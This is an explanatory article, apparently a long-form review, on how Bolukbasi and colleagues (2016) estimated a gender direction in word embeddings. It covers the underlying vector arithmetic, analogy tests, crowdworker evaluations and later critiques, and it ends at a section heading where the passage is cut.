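# Estimating a gender direction from paired word differences: the method of Bolukbasi et al. (2016)

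## Word vectors and what their differences mean

A word embedding gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. Programs use these vectors as rough representations of meaning, for instance to rank documents or to judge the sentiment of a sentence. A gender direction is a direction in the embedding that runs from words such as *he*, *man* and *son* towards words such as *she*, *woman* and *daughter*. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) estimated a gender direction by combining the vector differences of ten word pairs, such as *she* minus *he*, and used it to measure and reduce gender bias. Researchers have since debated how noisy the estimate is, what the estimated direction means, and whether removing it from the embedding removes the gender information.

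### Lengths, angles and projections

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The arrow (3, 4) goes three units right and four up, so its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both numbers by 5, a step called unit normalisation, gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For example, (0.6, 0.8) · (0.8, 0.6) = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Dividing the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. Unit vectors have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine is the usual measure of how similar two words are in an embedding.

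Real embeddings often have 300 dimensions, where two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.06 away from zero. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore well beyond what chance would give, even though two arrows drawn on paper with that cosine would look unrelated.

The projection of a vector on a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. For example, the dot product of the vector (2, 1) and the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. This is the signed length of the projection, so the projection is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the direction. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, calls this subtraction vector rejection and applies it to the word *bank*. He took the vector for *bank* from an embedding of historical newspapers and removed the projections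 on *cashier*, *depositors* and *check* in turn. The word nearest to the resulting vector, apart from *bank* itself, was *river*.

A subspace extends the idea from a line to a plane or something larger, always passing through the origin. In three dimensions, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the horizontal plane, meaning that adding multiples of them can reach every point on it. The vector (2, 3, 6) projects on this plane as (2, 3, 0), with (0, 0, 6) left over. That projection is the sum of the projections on the two spanning vectors, but adding them works only if the spanning vectors are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The pair (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) spans the same plane, but adding the two projections gives (4.16, 2.88, 0) because the sum counts their overlap twice.

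### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

The best-known embeddings come from word2vec, a method that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) developed at Google and described in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One version, the continuous bag-of-words model, predicts a word from the words around it. The other, the skip-gram model, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

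Skip-gram starts by giving each word two vectors of small random numbers, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. The program then moves through the text word by word, without being given any information about meaning. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced a version called negative sampling later the same year. In this version, the program compares each true neighbour with a few words drawn at random, 5 to 20 for a small corpus and 2 to 5 for a large one. It takes the dot product of the middle word's vector with each candidate's vector and turns it into a probability that the candidate is a real neighbour. It then adjusts the vectors slightly so that the true neighbour scores higher and the random words score lower. After billions of these adjustments, words that appear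 near similar words have similar vectors, because they need high dot products with the same neighbours.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) produces a similar table in a different way. It first counts how often each word occurs near each other word in the corpus. Then it fits vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count. Pennington and colleagues motivate this with *ice* and *steam*. A word that distinguishes the two is much more likely to occur near one than near the other, while other words are roughly as likely to occur near either. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was 1.36 for *water*, which goes with both, and 0.96 for *fashion*, which goes with neither.

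This example also explains why anyone would subtract one word's vector from another's. If dot products match logarithms of probabilities, then subtracting two word vectors subtracts two logarithms, which amounts to taking the logarithm of a ratio. For any neighbouring word *k*, and apart from a constant that is the same for every *k*,

(*ice* − *steam*) · *k* ≈ log [ P(*k* near *ice*) / P(*k* near *steam*) ].

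The right-hand side is about 2.2 for *solid*, about −2.5 for *gas*, and almost 0 for *fashion*. A difference vector thus summarizes how the words that appear near one word differ from those that appear near the other. The vector *she* minus *he* records which words appear more often near *she* than near *he*, whatever the reason.

### Analogies as arithmetic

The discovery that made difference vectors famous predates word2vec's own results. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from a recurrent neural network, a model that reads text in sequence and predicts the next word, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector very close to *queen*. In other words, *man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen*, or

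*man* − *woman* ≈ *king* − *queen*.

This two-dimensional example uses invented numbers to show the procedure. Let *man* be (1, 1), *woman* (1, 3), *king* (4, 1.5) and *queen* (4.2, 3.3). Then *woman* − *man* is (0, 2), and adding it to *king* gives (4, 3.5). No word has exactly this vector, so the program chooses the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it, which is *queen* at 0.999, compared with 0.94 for *king*. The cosine between the two difference vectors, (0, 2) and (0.2, 1.8), is 0.99.

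Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also wrote 8,000 grammatical questions of the same form (*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?). They got almost 40% right using their largest set of vectors, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing. Mikolov and the word2vec team then built a test of 19,544 questions, including some on male and female counterparts such as *brother* and *sister*. The team also reported that averaging the differences of ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised their best model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. They did not analyse the gain, but it is early evidence that one pair gives a poor estimate of a relation.

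The method assumes that pairs of words in the same relation have roughly parallel differences. In the idealised version that Bolukbasi and colleagues give for gender, which they call a caricature, *grandmother* is *wise* plus *gal* and *grandfather* is *wise* plus *guy*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *gal* minus *guy*, as it would for every other pair. In practice the differences are not parallel, partly because *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, is also a verb for exempting something from a new rule.

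*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of why the assumption might hold roughly. It represents each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine) and assumes that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others. Switching a word from masculine to feminine then multiplies the probability of each neighbour by a factor that is the same for *king* as for *man*. Logarithms turn equal factors into equal added amounts, so in an embedding built from logarithms the differences are exactly parallel. The model also explains an earlier finding that analogies survive when the word pairs that exemplify the relation are deleted from the corpus statistics, because the regularity comes from the words' co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, of which the pair is a tiny part.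 Real words often violate the independence assumption, and theorists are still studying the question. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), for example, tracks the cosine between matching differences during training.

### How parallel the differences are

Success on analogy questions is weaker evidence for parallel differences than it looks, because the standard procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction and found that the nearest word was then the third word of the question in 93% of cases. For "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?", computed as *king* − *man* + *woman*, the program would usually return *king*. He also ignored the example pair and answered with the nearest neighbour of the third word. This gave the right answer for 70%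 of plural nouns, because words like *bananas* and *banana* are close together.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the differences between word vectors directly. They took forty relations with up to fifty word pairs each, computed the difference vector of every pair in Google's published word2vec embedding, and averaged the cosines between differences of the same relation. For comparison, they shuffled the pairs, so that *France* might be paired with *Beijing*. Their pairing consistency score measures how well the cosines separate true pairs from shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

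| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular and plural) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world (country and capital) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Pairs of words drawn entirely at random averaged 0.000. The true pairs scored clearly higher, so the embedding contains regularities. But a cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, so "roughly parallel" is a generous description.

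The shuffled column matters more for what follows. Country names occupy one region of the embedding and capitals another, so the vector from any country to any capital points in broadly the same direction, whether or not the two belong together. Shuffling therefore barely reduces the agreement in the country-capital row. A set of differences can agree on a direction because two classes of word lie apart, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the matching within pairs contributed anything.

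### Principal components

When vectors point in only roughly the same direction, one way to estimate the direction they share is to average them. Another is to take their first principal component, the direction along which the vectors have the greatest sum of squared projections.

The four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have squared lengths of 18, 18, 2 and 2, which add up to 40. Their projections on the horizontal axis have squares of 9, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 20. Their projections on the rising diagonal have squares of 18, 18, 0 and 0, which add up to 36. The rising diagonal is the first principal component because no other direction gives a larger sum, and its explained share is 36/40, or 90%. The second component is the direction with the largest sum among those at a right angle to the first. Here it is the falling diagonal, which explains the remaining 10%. A principal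 component has no preferred sign, since reversing its direction leaves the squares unchanged.

If the whole cloud is moved ten units to the right, its mean becomes (10, 0) and its shape stays the same. But the sum of squared projections is now greatest along a line only about 2 degrees from the horizontal, with an explained share of 96%. That line reflects the cloud's position and shows almost nothing about its spread. Subtracting the mean from every point first, which is called centring, makes the diagonal the best line again, with an explained share of 90%. Standard software centres automatically, which is wrong when the cloud's position is of interest rather than its spread.

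The technique is often used to plot high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. Mikolov and colleagues reduced 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and capitals to their first two principal components. In the resulting plot, countries and capitals form two groups, with similar arrows joining each country to its capital.

Principal components can also show how much a set of difference vectors has in common. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, did this for a close mathematical approximation of word2vec trained on Wikipedia. For relations with about thirty pairs each, they computed the sum of squared projections along every component. They did not centre the vectors first, since that would have subtracted the mean difference, the signal they were looking for. One component had a far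 larger sum than the others, which resembled random noise. They conclude that each difference vector behaves like the mean difference plus a random part of its own. The stronger the signal was relative to the noise, the better the embedding solved analogies of that kind.

### Gendered by definition and gendered by stereotype

*Sister* means a female sibling, so its association with women is part of its definition. The definition of *nurse* doesn't specify gender, yet in embeddings the word lies closer to *woman* than to *man*. Bolukbasi and colleagues build their method on this distinction. They count words like *brother*, *sister* and *businesswoman* as gender-specific, and treat the rest, such as *flight attendant* and *shoes*, as gender-neutral. When asked for examples, American crowdworkers gave *waitress* and *menswear* as gendered by definition, and *sewing* and *football* as gendered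 by stereotype. Analogy arithmetic does not separate the two kinds of association, and the subtraction that links *king* to *queen* also links *computer programmer* to *homemaker*.

In this literature, "bias" means that a word that is gender-neutral by definition is closer to one side of a gender pair than to the other. It is not enough that *nurse* is near *woman*, since both words refer to people and *nurse* is fairly near *man* too. A stereotype is a bias that a group of people widely shares. Statisticians also use "bias" for a systematic error in an estimate, but such an error in the estimated gender direction is a different fault from bias in the embedding.

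Counting phrases would not reveal this kind of bias. *Male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, because writers tend to omit the gender readers expect, so a simple count would suggest that nursing is a male occupation. The embedding still places *nurse* nearer to *female* than to *male*, because it draws on all the contexts in which *nurse* appears.

The projection of a word on a gender direction is a single number. *Sister* and *nurse* can both score towards *she*, and the number alone can't show that the first association comes from the word's definition and the second from a stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that a different direction in the embedding separates gender-specific from neutral words fairly well, but people still have to judge which words should count as neutral. They restricted their crowdworkers to the United States partly because gender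 associations differ between cultures.

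## Gender directions from one or two pairs, 2015 to 2016

### Schmidt's teacher reviews

In October 2015, Schmidt (2015) introduced a word2vec model that he had trained on about 14 million reviews of teachers from RateMyProfessors.com. He was writing for scholars in the digital humanities, who study texts with computers. The model is a skip-gram model with 500 dimensions, trained on lower-case text. Schmidt dropped words that are usually capitalized, assuming they were names. A few days later, in the post that applies vector rejection to the word *bank*, he used the model to examine how students write about men and women.

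His gender direction was the vector for *she* minus the vector for *he*. He computed the cosine of every word with this difference and plotted the words with cosines above 0.25 or below −0.25. Chance alone gives cosines of about 0.04 in 500 dimensions, so these words lean strongly to one side. Besides pronouns, they included *prick* and *jerk* on the *he* side, and *spunky*, *ditzy*, *flighty*, *feminist* and *goddess* on the *she* side.

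A word's score in this model depends on the gender of the person students are writing about when they use it, which may differ from the gender of the person the word names. *Husband* falls on the side of *she* because husbands come up mainly in reviews of women, and *wife* falls on the side of *he*.

Schmidt also built a gender direction from groups of words, subtracting *man, he, his, him, mr, himself, herself* from *woman, she, her, hers, ms, herself*. According to his software's manual page, *VectorSpaceModel subsetting*, selecting several words returns their average by default, so this direction is one average minus another. This calculation doesn't need matched pairs, so the groups can have different numbers of words, here seven and six. *Herself* is in both groups, apparently by mistake, but it has little effect because its net weight is only 1/6 − 1/7, or about 0.02.

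To remove gender from the embedding, Schmidt went back to single pairs. He subtracted from each word's vector its projection on *he* minus *she*, then subtracted from the result its projection on *man* minus *woman*. The words nearest to *she* changed as follows.

| Embedding | Nearest words to *she*, in order |
|---|---|
| Original | her, shes, lady, woman, herself, ms, mrs, and, bubbly |
| After both removals | he, her, his, and, that, guy, is, also, the |

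*Guy* moved from 1,826th to about sixth among the words most similar to *she*. *Ditzy* and *bubbly* dropped out of the top twenty, and *professor* replaced *teacher*. Schmidt attributes the last change to students using the grander title more often for men.

Part of the result follows from the arithmetic. Subtracting the projection on *he* minus *she* removes the whole difference between those two words, making their vectors identical, so *he* had to come first. Words close to *he*, such as *his* and *guy*, moved up with it. The rise of *professor* is more informative because it reflects a habit of the reviewers that Schmidt did not build into the calculation.

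Removing two directions one after the other also leaves part of the vector in the plane they span, unless the directions are at right angles. In the earlier example, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) span the horizontal plane. Removing the first direction from (2, 3, 6) leaves (0, 3, 6), and removing the second from that leaves (−1.44, 1.08, 6). The first entry is no longer 0, so the second removal has partly undone the first. Removing the whole plane would have left (0, 0, 6).

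Schmidt's stated aim was to understand gendered language rather than correct it, and he used the altered embedding mainly to explore vocabulary. *Bossy*, whose nearest neighbour had been *pushy*, moved close to *arrogant* and *cocky*. He also searched for masculine and feminine words that were each other's closest counterparts after he removed both directions, and found 377 such pairs. The list begins with pronouns and family terms and continues with *genius* and *goddess*, *surgeon* and *nurse*, and *grumpy* and *crabby*. Such lists can help a researcher decide what to look for in the reviews, but Schmidt did not compare them with human judgements of what is stereotyped.

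### Occupations between *she* and *he*

In 2016, a group that had worked independently of Schmidt made a comparison with human judgement. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) presented *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* at a workshop in June. They used Google's word2vec embedding, which has 300 dimensions and was trained on about 100 billion words of news. They took a list of common professions, left out those that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and computed each one's projection on *he* minus *she*. They said their work initiated the study of stereotypes in word embeddings. When the group submitted a paper to the NIPS machine learning conference, a reviewer objected to that claim and pointed to Schmidt's post.

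The June paper uses the same difference to reduce the bias. Crowdworkers suggested 438 words likely to reflect gender stereotypes, such as *manager* and *nurse*. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 350 of them to fit a linear transformation of the embedding that shrinks the words' projections on *he* minus *she* while changing the similarities among other words as little as possible. On the remaining 88 words, the variance of the projections fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while among randomly chosen background words it barely changed, from 0.005 to 0.0055. The transformation therefore works on words not used to fit it. But the test measures gender along the same direction that the transformation suppresses, so it would miss any gender information elsewhere in the vectors.

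The better-known paper, with the *computer programmer* analogy in its title, followed in July. In it, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by their projection on *she* minus *he*. The occupations furthest towards *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian*, *socialite* and *hairdresser*. Those furthest towards *he* were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher*, *captain* and *architect*. In a talk that November, they gave the number of occupations as 327.

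To test whether people agreed with this ranking, the group asked ten American crowdworkers to judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. They then compared the ratings with the projections using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.51, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call strong. Its square is 0.26, so the variation in one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The direction partly reflects gender stereotypes that people recognise, but it would poorly predict how they rate any particular occupation.

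The group repeated the projections in a GloVe embedding trained on text from the web. The occupations fell in much the same order in both embeddings, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern can't come only from the news articles or only from the word2vec method. But both rankings rely on *she* and *he*, so their agreement doesn't show that another pair of words would produce a similar ranking.

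Bolukbasi and colleagues chose *she* and *he* because they are frequent and have fewer other meanings than *woman* and *man*. *Man*, for example, can also refer to humanity in general. In the June paper they report that *man* and *woman* gave similar but noisier results. A NIPS reviewer agreed that *he* and *she* were the better choice, and suggested that averaging several pairs might be more robust.

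### A generator of analogies

Anyone who asks "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?" has already chosen *doctor*, perhaps because they expect a biased answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a method that needs only the seed pair, here *man* and *woman*, and finds the other two words.

They began with the 50,000 most frequent entries in Google's embedding and kept the lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters. This left 26,377 entries, which they scaled to length 1. These form about 700 million ordered pairs (*x*, *y*), and each pair receives the score

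S(*x*, *y*) = cos(*she* − *he*, *x* − *y*) if the distance between *x* and *y* is at most 1, and 0 otherwise.

The cosine is highest for pairs whose difference points in the same direction as *she* minus *he*, whatever its length. The distance limit ensures that the two words have something in common. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine between them, so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5, or an angle of at most 60 degrees. The program outputs the highest-scoring pairs, using each *x* only once.

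Without the limit, the method fails because, given *he*, *she* and almost any other word, the highest-scoring partner is *her*. *Her* differs from a random word mainly in being much more feminine, so the vector from that word to *her* lines up well with *she* minus *he* even though the two words are unrelated.

The group also compared the new score with a simpler rule that selects pairs whose difference is closest to *she* minus *he* in both length and direction. After they removed gender-specific words, the simpler rule produced pairs such as *seventh* and *sixth*, or *east* and *west*, most of which have little to do with gender. The new score produced *petite* and *lanky*, *volleyball* and *football*, and *cupcakes* and *pizzas*.

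Ten crowdworkers then judged whether each of the top 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that 72 pairs were rated appropriate by at least five workers, including *queen* and *king*, and *convent* and *monastery*, and that 29 were rated stereotyped by at least five, including *sewing* and *carpentry*, and *nurse* and *surgeon*. The second count doesn't quite match the votes listed in the paper's appendix, where 29 pairs have six or more votes for stereotype and another nine have exactly five.

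A pair could count as both appropriate and stereotyped, as *hairdresser* and *barber* did with six votes for appropriate and five for stereotyped. By the paper's totals, at least 49 of the 150 pairs were neither, including *kinda* and *guy*, and *pink* and *red*. The generator thus produces many real gender counterparts but also a lot of noise.

The June paper describes a larger test of nearly the same method, with 1,000 analogies from a vocabulary that included names. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that 21% of the workers' judgements were "stereotypical" and 32% "nonsensical". All ten workers saw a stereotype in the analogy pairing *hockey* with *figure skating* and in the one pairing *Sports Illustrated* with *Vanity Fair*. Of the 1,000 analogies, 505 received no "stereotypical" judgements.

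### Why the program could not answer "doctor"

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the most famous analogy, *man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker*, came from the standard formula rather than the generator. The formula finds the word nearest to *computer programmer* − *man* + *woman*. *Computer programmer* is outside the generator's vocabulary because it is only the 57,255th most frequent entry in the embedding.

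They object mainly to the usual rule that words in the question can't be answers. The rule makes sense for *king* and *queen*, where the answer has to be a new word, but it prevents any embedding, however fair, from producing the answer that *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to *doctor*. In the journal version, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) reran well-known examples with and without the restrictions. For the 2016 generator, they fixed the first word of the pair and searched for the best partner.

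| Question | Standard formula, usual rule | Standard formula, input words allowed | 2016 score, original settings | 2016 score, restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| *he* : *doctor* :: *she* : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| *man* : *computer programmer* :: *woman* : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

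When input words are allowed as answers, the standard formula returns the occupation it was given. This doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased, because the formula usually returns an input word whatever the question, as Linzen had found. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words, the formula's accuracy on the standard analogy test, averaged over the types of question, fell from 0.71 to 0.21. Neither version is a good test of bias, because the formula can't return *doctor* when input words are excluded and can hardly return anything else when they are allowed.

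Kai-Wei Chang replied on behalf of Bolukbasi and colleagues on 30 May 2019 that the appendix of the July paper discusses this problem, and that they had designed a different algorithm because of it. The appendix does discuss it, and the 150 crowd-tested analogies do come from that algorithm, but the paper's title and opening examples rely on the standard formula.

The generator can't return *doctor* for *doctor* either. A word minus itself is the zero vector, which has no direction, so the pair scores 0. The generator selects the best gendered counterpart of a word and can't indicate that the word doesn't need one. The changes in the last two columns of the table come mostly from the larger vocabulary, which includes *gynecologist* and *computer programmer*.

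The generator's answers also depend on its distance limit and vocabulary size. For "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?", Nissim and colleagues used the original 50,000 words and got *doctors* at a limit of 0.8, *nurse* at 0.9, *midwife* at 1.0 and *woman* at 1.2. With 100,000 words, they got *gynecologist* at every limit they tried in that range. There is no list of correct answers for tuning the limit, and one of the NIPS reviewers had already complained that the paper did not analyze it.

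*Gynecologist* is also hard to interpret. It may reflect a belief about which doctors are women, or only that gynecologists treat women. In the preprint, Nissim and colleagues replaced *woman* with *dog* in the analogy for *doctor* and got *veterinarian*. Veterinarians treat dogs, so the formula may well be matching doctors to their patients for *woman* too.

People can also distort the results when they choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias in which Manzini and co-authors accidentally reversed an analogy question. By looking further down the list of results, they still found an answer that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that the generator leaves less room for such choices, because it takes only two words as input and ranks all the pairs itself.

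### Word similarity and *homemaker*

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, offer another explanation of the *homemaker* analogy. They point out that *man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77 in Google's embedding, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. The closer two vectors are, the less effect subtracting one and adding the other has. If the two were identical, *computer programmer* − *man* + *woman* would equal *computer programmer*, and the formula would return the nearest word that the rule permits. *Homemaker* has a cosine of 0.50 with *computer programmer*, which Zhang and colleagues consider high enough to explain its appearance without any gender bias.

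To show the effect, they asked "*man* is to *apple* as *woman* is to what?" and got *apples*. They then took 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals, from the word2vec team's analogy test, and asked the same question with the first word of each pair in place of *apple*. The formula returned the second word for 22% of all the pairs and 76% of the plural-noun pairs. *Man* and *woman* have nothing to do with plurals, so a plausible answer doesn't prove that the second pair of words is related in the same way as the first.

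This is a good reason to distrust single analogies, but it doesn't show that gender played no part in *homemaker*. For vectors of length 1, the formula ranks each candidate word *w* by the sum

*w* · *computer programmer* + *w* · (*woman* − *man*).

The first term measures similarity and the second measures gender. A cosine of 0.77 means that *woman* − *man* has a length of about 0.68, so the second term is small but not negligible. If a gender-neutral word had a cosine of 0.6 with *computer programmer*, *homemaker*, at 0.5, would score higher if its gender term were greater than 0.1. That requires a cosine of only about 0.15 with *woman* − *man*. Similarity explains why the answer is close to *computer programmer*, but gender can still determine which nearby word is chosen. Separating the two effects would require checking whether *homemaker* remains the top answer without the gender term,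 as Linzen did for other analogies by ignoring the example pair.

Zhang and colleagues also criticize the generator, arguing that it merely returns pairs of similar words. They say its distance limit requires a distance of exactly 1, but the July paper requires at most 1. More importantly, the limit only determines which pairs are eligible. The generator ranks them by the angle between the two differences, and the similarity of *she* and *he* does not affect that angle because a cosine ignores length. If the generator selected only for similarity, the top of its list would be mostly plurals and near-synonyms, but the crowdworkers judged almost half of the pairs to be appropriate gender analogies.

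### Findings from a single pair

The occupation results are the strongest of this early evidence because neither objection to the analogies applies to them. A projection requires neither a rule about input words nor a distance limit, and it can be zero. *Homemaker* has the largest projection towards *she* of the occupations, regardless of why it appears in the analogy. The generated analogies are weaker evidence. They show that the embedding contains stereotyped contrasts such as *nurse* and *surgeon*, but the figure of 29 out of 150 does not measure how biased the embedding is, because it depends on the vocabulary and the distance limit.

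All of these results, including the occupation ranking and the analogies, use *she* and *he* alone. The July paper also contains the ten-pair gender direction, but as Zhang and colleagues observe, Bolukbasi and colleagues used one pair to identify bias and ten to remove it. The correlations of 0.51 and 0.81 therefore do not show how well the ten-pair direction would have matched the crowd's ratings, or how consistent it would have been between embeddings.

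## July 2016: ten pairs in place of one

In the second half of the July paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the single *she*–*he* difference with a direction estimated from ten seed pairs, because individual pairs "do not always behave as expected". They say the differences between feminine and masculine words are not parallel in a real embedding because words have several senses, each pair has its own associations, and finite text adds noise.

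### Why pairs disagree

*Man* can be an exclamation ("oh man!"), a word for people in general, or a verb, as in "man the station". Writers rarely use *woman* in these ways. An embedding gives each spelling a single vector that blends all its senses, so *woman* minus *man* mixes the difference between female and male with traces of these other uses. The pair *grandmother* and *grandfather* has a different error, because the verb *grandfather* pulls that word's vector towards legal vocabulary, while the verb *man* pulls towards crews and equipment.

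Pairs can also differ in their associations when neither word has a second sense. *Babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the gap is larger than for other gender pairs. A direction built from *grandmother* minus *grandfather* would make *babysit* look more feminine than directions built from most other pairs would.

One of the ten pairs is *female*–*male*, yet both words fall on the feminine side of the gender direction, with *female* further along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that the cause is phrases such as "male nurse" and "male escort", which place *male* in contexts that are mostly about women. Writers don't use *he* as a label in this way, so *she*–*he* should be largely free of this distortion.

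Random error comes from the limited amount of text. Suppose *gal* occurs near *horse* nine times per billion words on average. In any one billion words, the count could easily be 6 or 12. GloVe fits the logarithms of such counts, and the logarithm of 12 is 0.69 higher than that of 6. For a common word such as *she*, the average count might be 900, with a typical chance deviation of about 30, which changes the logarithm by only 0.03. Rare seed words therefore tend to give noisier differences than common ones.

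Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, tested how sensitive a difference vector is to word counts. They trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, then trained it again with the sentences containing *boy* sampled twice. This made *boy* more frequent but left its contexts the same. The length of the *boy*–*girl* difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man*–*woman*, and its cosines with the other differences changed more than the cosines among those others. Raising the frequency of *daughter* had a similar effect on *daughter*–*son*. The experiment shows that changing one word's frequency can alter the difference for its own pair while leaving the others largely unchanged. The 5.8% is not an estimate of random error, however, because chance would never double the count of a common word.

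A larger corpus reduces only the random error. Even with unlimited text, *man* would still be a verb and *babysit* closer to *grandmother*. Combining pairs can reduce all three kinds of error if the errors differ from pair to pair.

### The ten pairs and the crowd's words

To check that the pairs match what people mean by gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave American crowdworkers a questionnaire asking for ten or more words in each of four categories: definitionally male, definitionally female, stereotypically male and stereotypically female. They then made one list of words gendered by definition and another of words gendered by stereotype, each containing the 50 male and 50 female words that workers suggested most often.

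Each pair then served as a classifier. *She*–*he*, for example, labels a word female if its vector is closer to *she* than to *he*. Because the vectors have length 1, this is true exactly when the word's dot product with the difference vector, *she* minus *he*, is positive.

| Seed pair | Accuracy, definitional words | Accuracy, stereotypical words |
|---|---|---|
| *she*–*he* | 92% | 89% |
| *her*–*his* | 84% | 87% |
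| *woman*–*man* | 90% | 83% |
| *Mary*–*John* | 75% | 87% |
| *herself*–*himself* | 93% | 89% |
| *daughter*–*son* | 93% | 91% |
| *mother*–*father* | 91% | 85% |
| *gal*–*guy* | 85% | 85% |
| *girl*–*boy* | 90% | 86% |
| *female*–*male* | 84% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so every pair is quite informative about gender. One percentage point is one word, so the gap between *she*–*he* and *daughter*–*son* is too small to mean anything. The low scores of *Mary*–*John* on definitional words and *female*–*male* on stereotypical ones are harder to attribute to chance. As Zhang and colleagues point out, *Mary* and *John* are not linguistic opposites the way *she* and *he* are. Phrases like "male nurse" bring *male* closer to words that people associate with women, which may explain part of the low score of *female*–*male*.

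The two columns are also similar, averaging 88% for definitional words and 86% for stereotypical ones. *Her*–*his* and *Mary*–*John* even do better on the stereotypical words. The pairs contrast female and male by definition or, for the names, by convention, but their differences separate stereotypical words such as *sewing* and *football* almost as well as definitional words such as *waitress* and *menswear*. Combining ten such differences can't be expected to produce a direction that represents only definitional gender.

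The questionnaire may have made the test easier, because its examples for each category may have influenced the answers. They included *king* and *dude* for definitionally male words and *queen*, *Jane* and *girl* for definitionally female ones. *Girl* is also a seed word. If it was among the 50 female words, *girl*–*boy* was bound to classify it correctly, because no vector is closer to *girl* than its own. In the reviews that NIPS (2016) published, one reviewer asked for more justification for using crowdsourced words, and for annotators from Western Europe as well as the United States.

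A more important limit is that both lists contain only words that many people already consider gendered. Such words can lie so far to one side that even a poorly aimed direction classifies them correctly. Take two invented difference vectors, (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), which share only their first component. A strongly gendered word at (0.3, 0.1, −0.1) scores 0.28 on the first and 0.14 on the second, so it is classified as female on both. A weakly gendered word at (0.05, 0.1, −0.1) scores 0.11 and −0.04, so it is classified as female on the first and male on the second. Many occupation words are likely to be weakly gendered, and researchers most want reliable scores for these words.

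Bolukbasi and colleagues give accuracies only for the single pairs, so the table doesn't show whether the combined direction classifies words better than *she*–*he* or *daughter*–*son* does alone. They also don't explain why they chose these ten pairs, as Zhang and colleagues later complained. The paper's own list of 218 gender-specific words contains several other obvious candidates, including *sister* and *brother*, *aunt* and *uncle*, and *queen* and *king*. The code that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with the paper reads the ten pairs from a separate data file, so other researchers can replace them without rewriting the method.

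### How averaging reduces error

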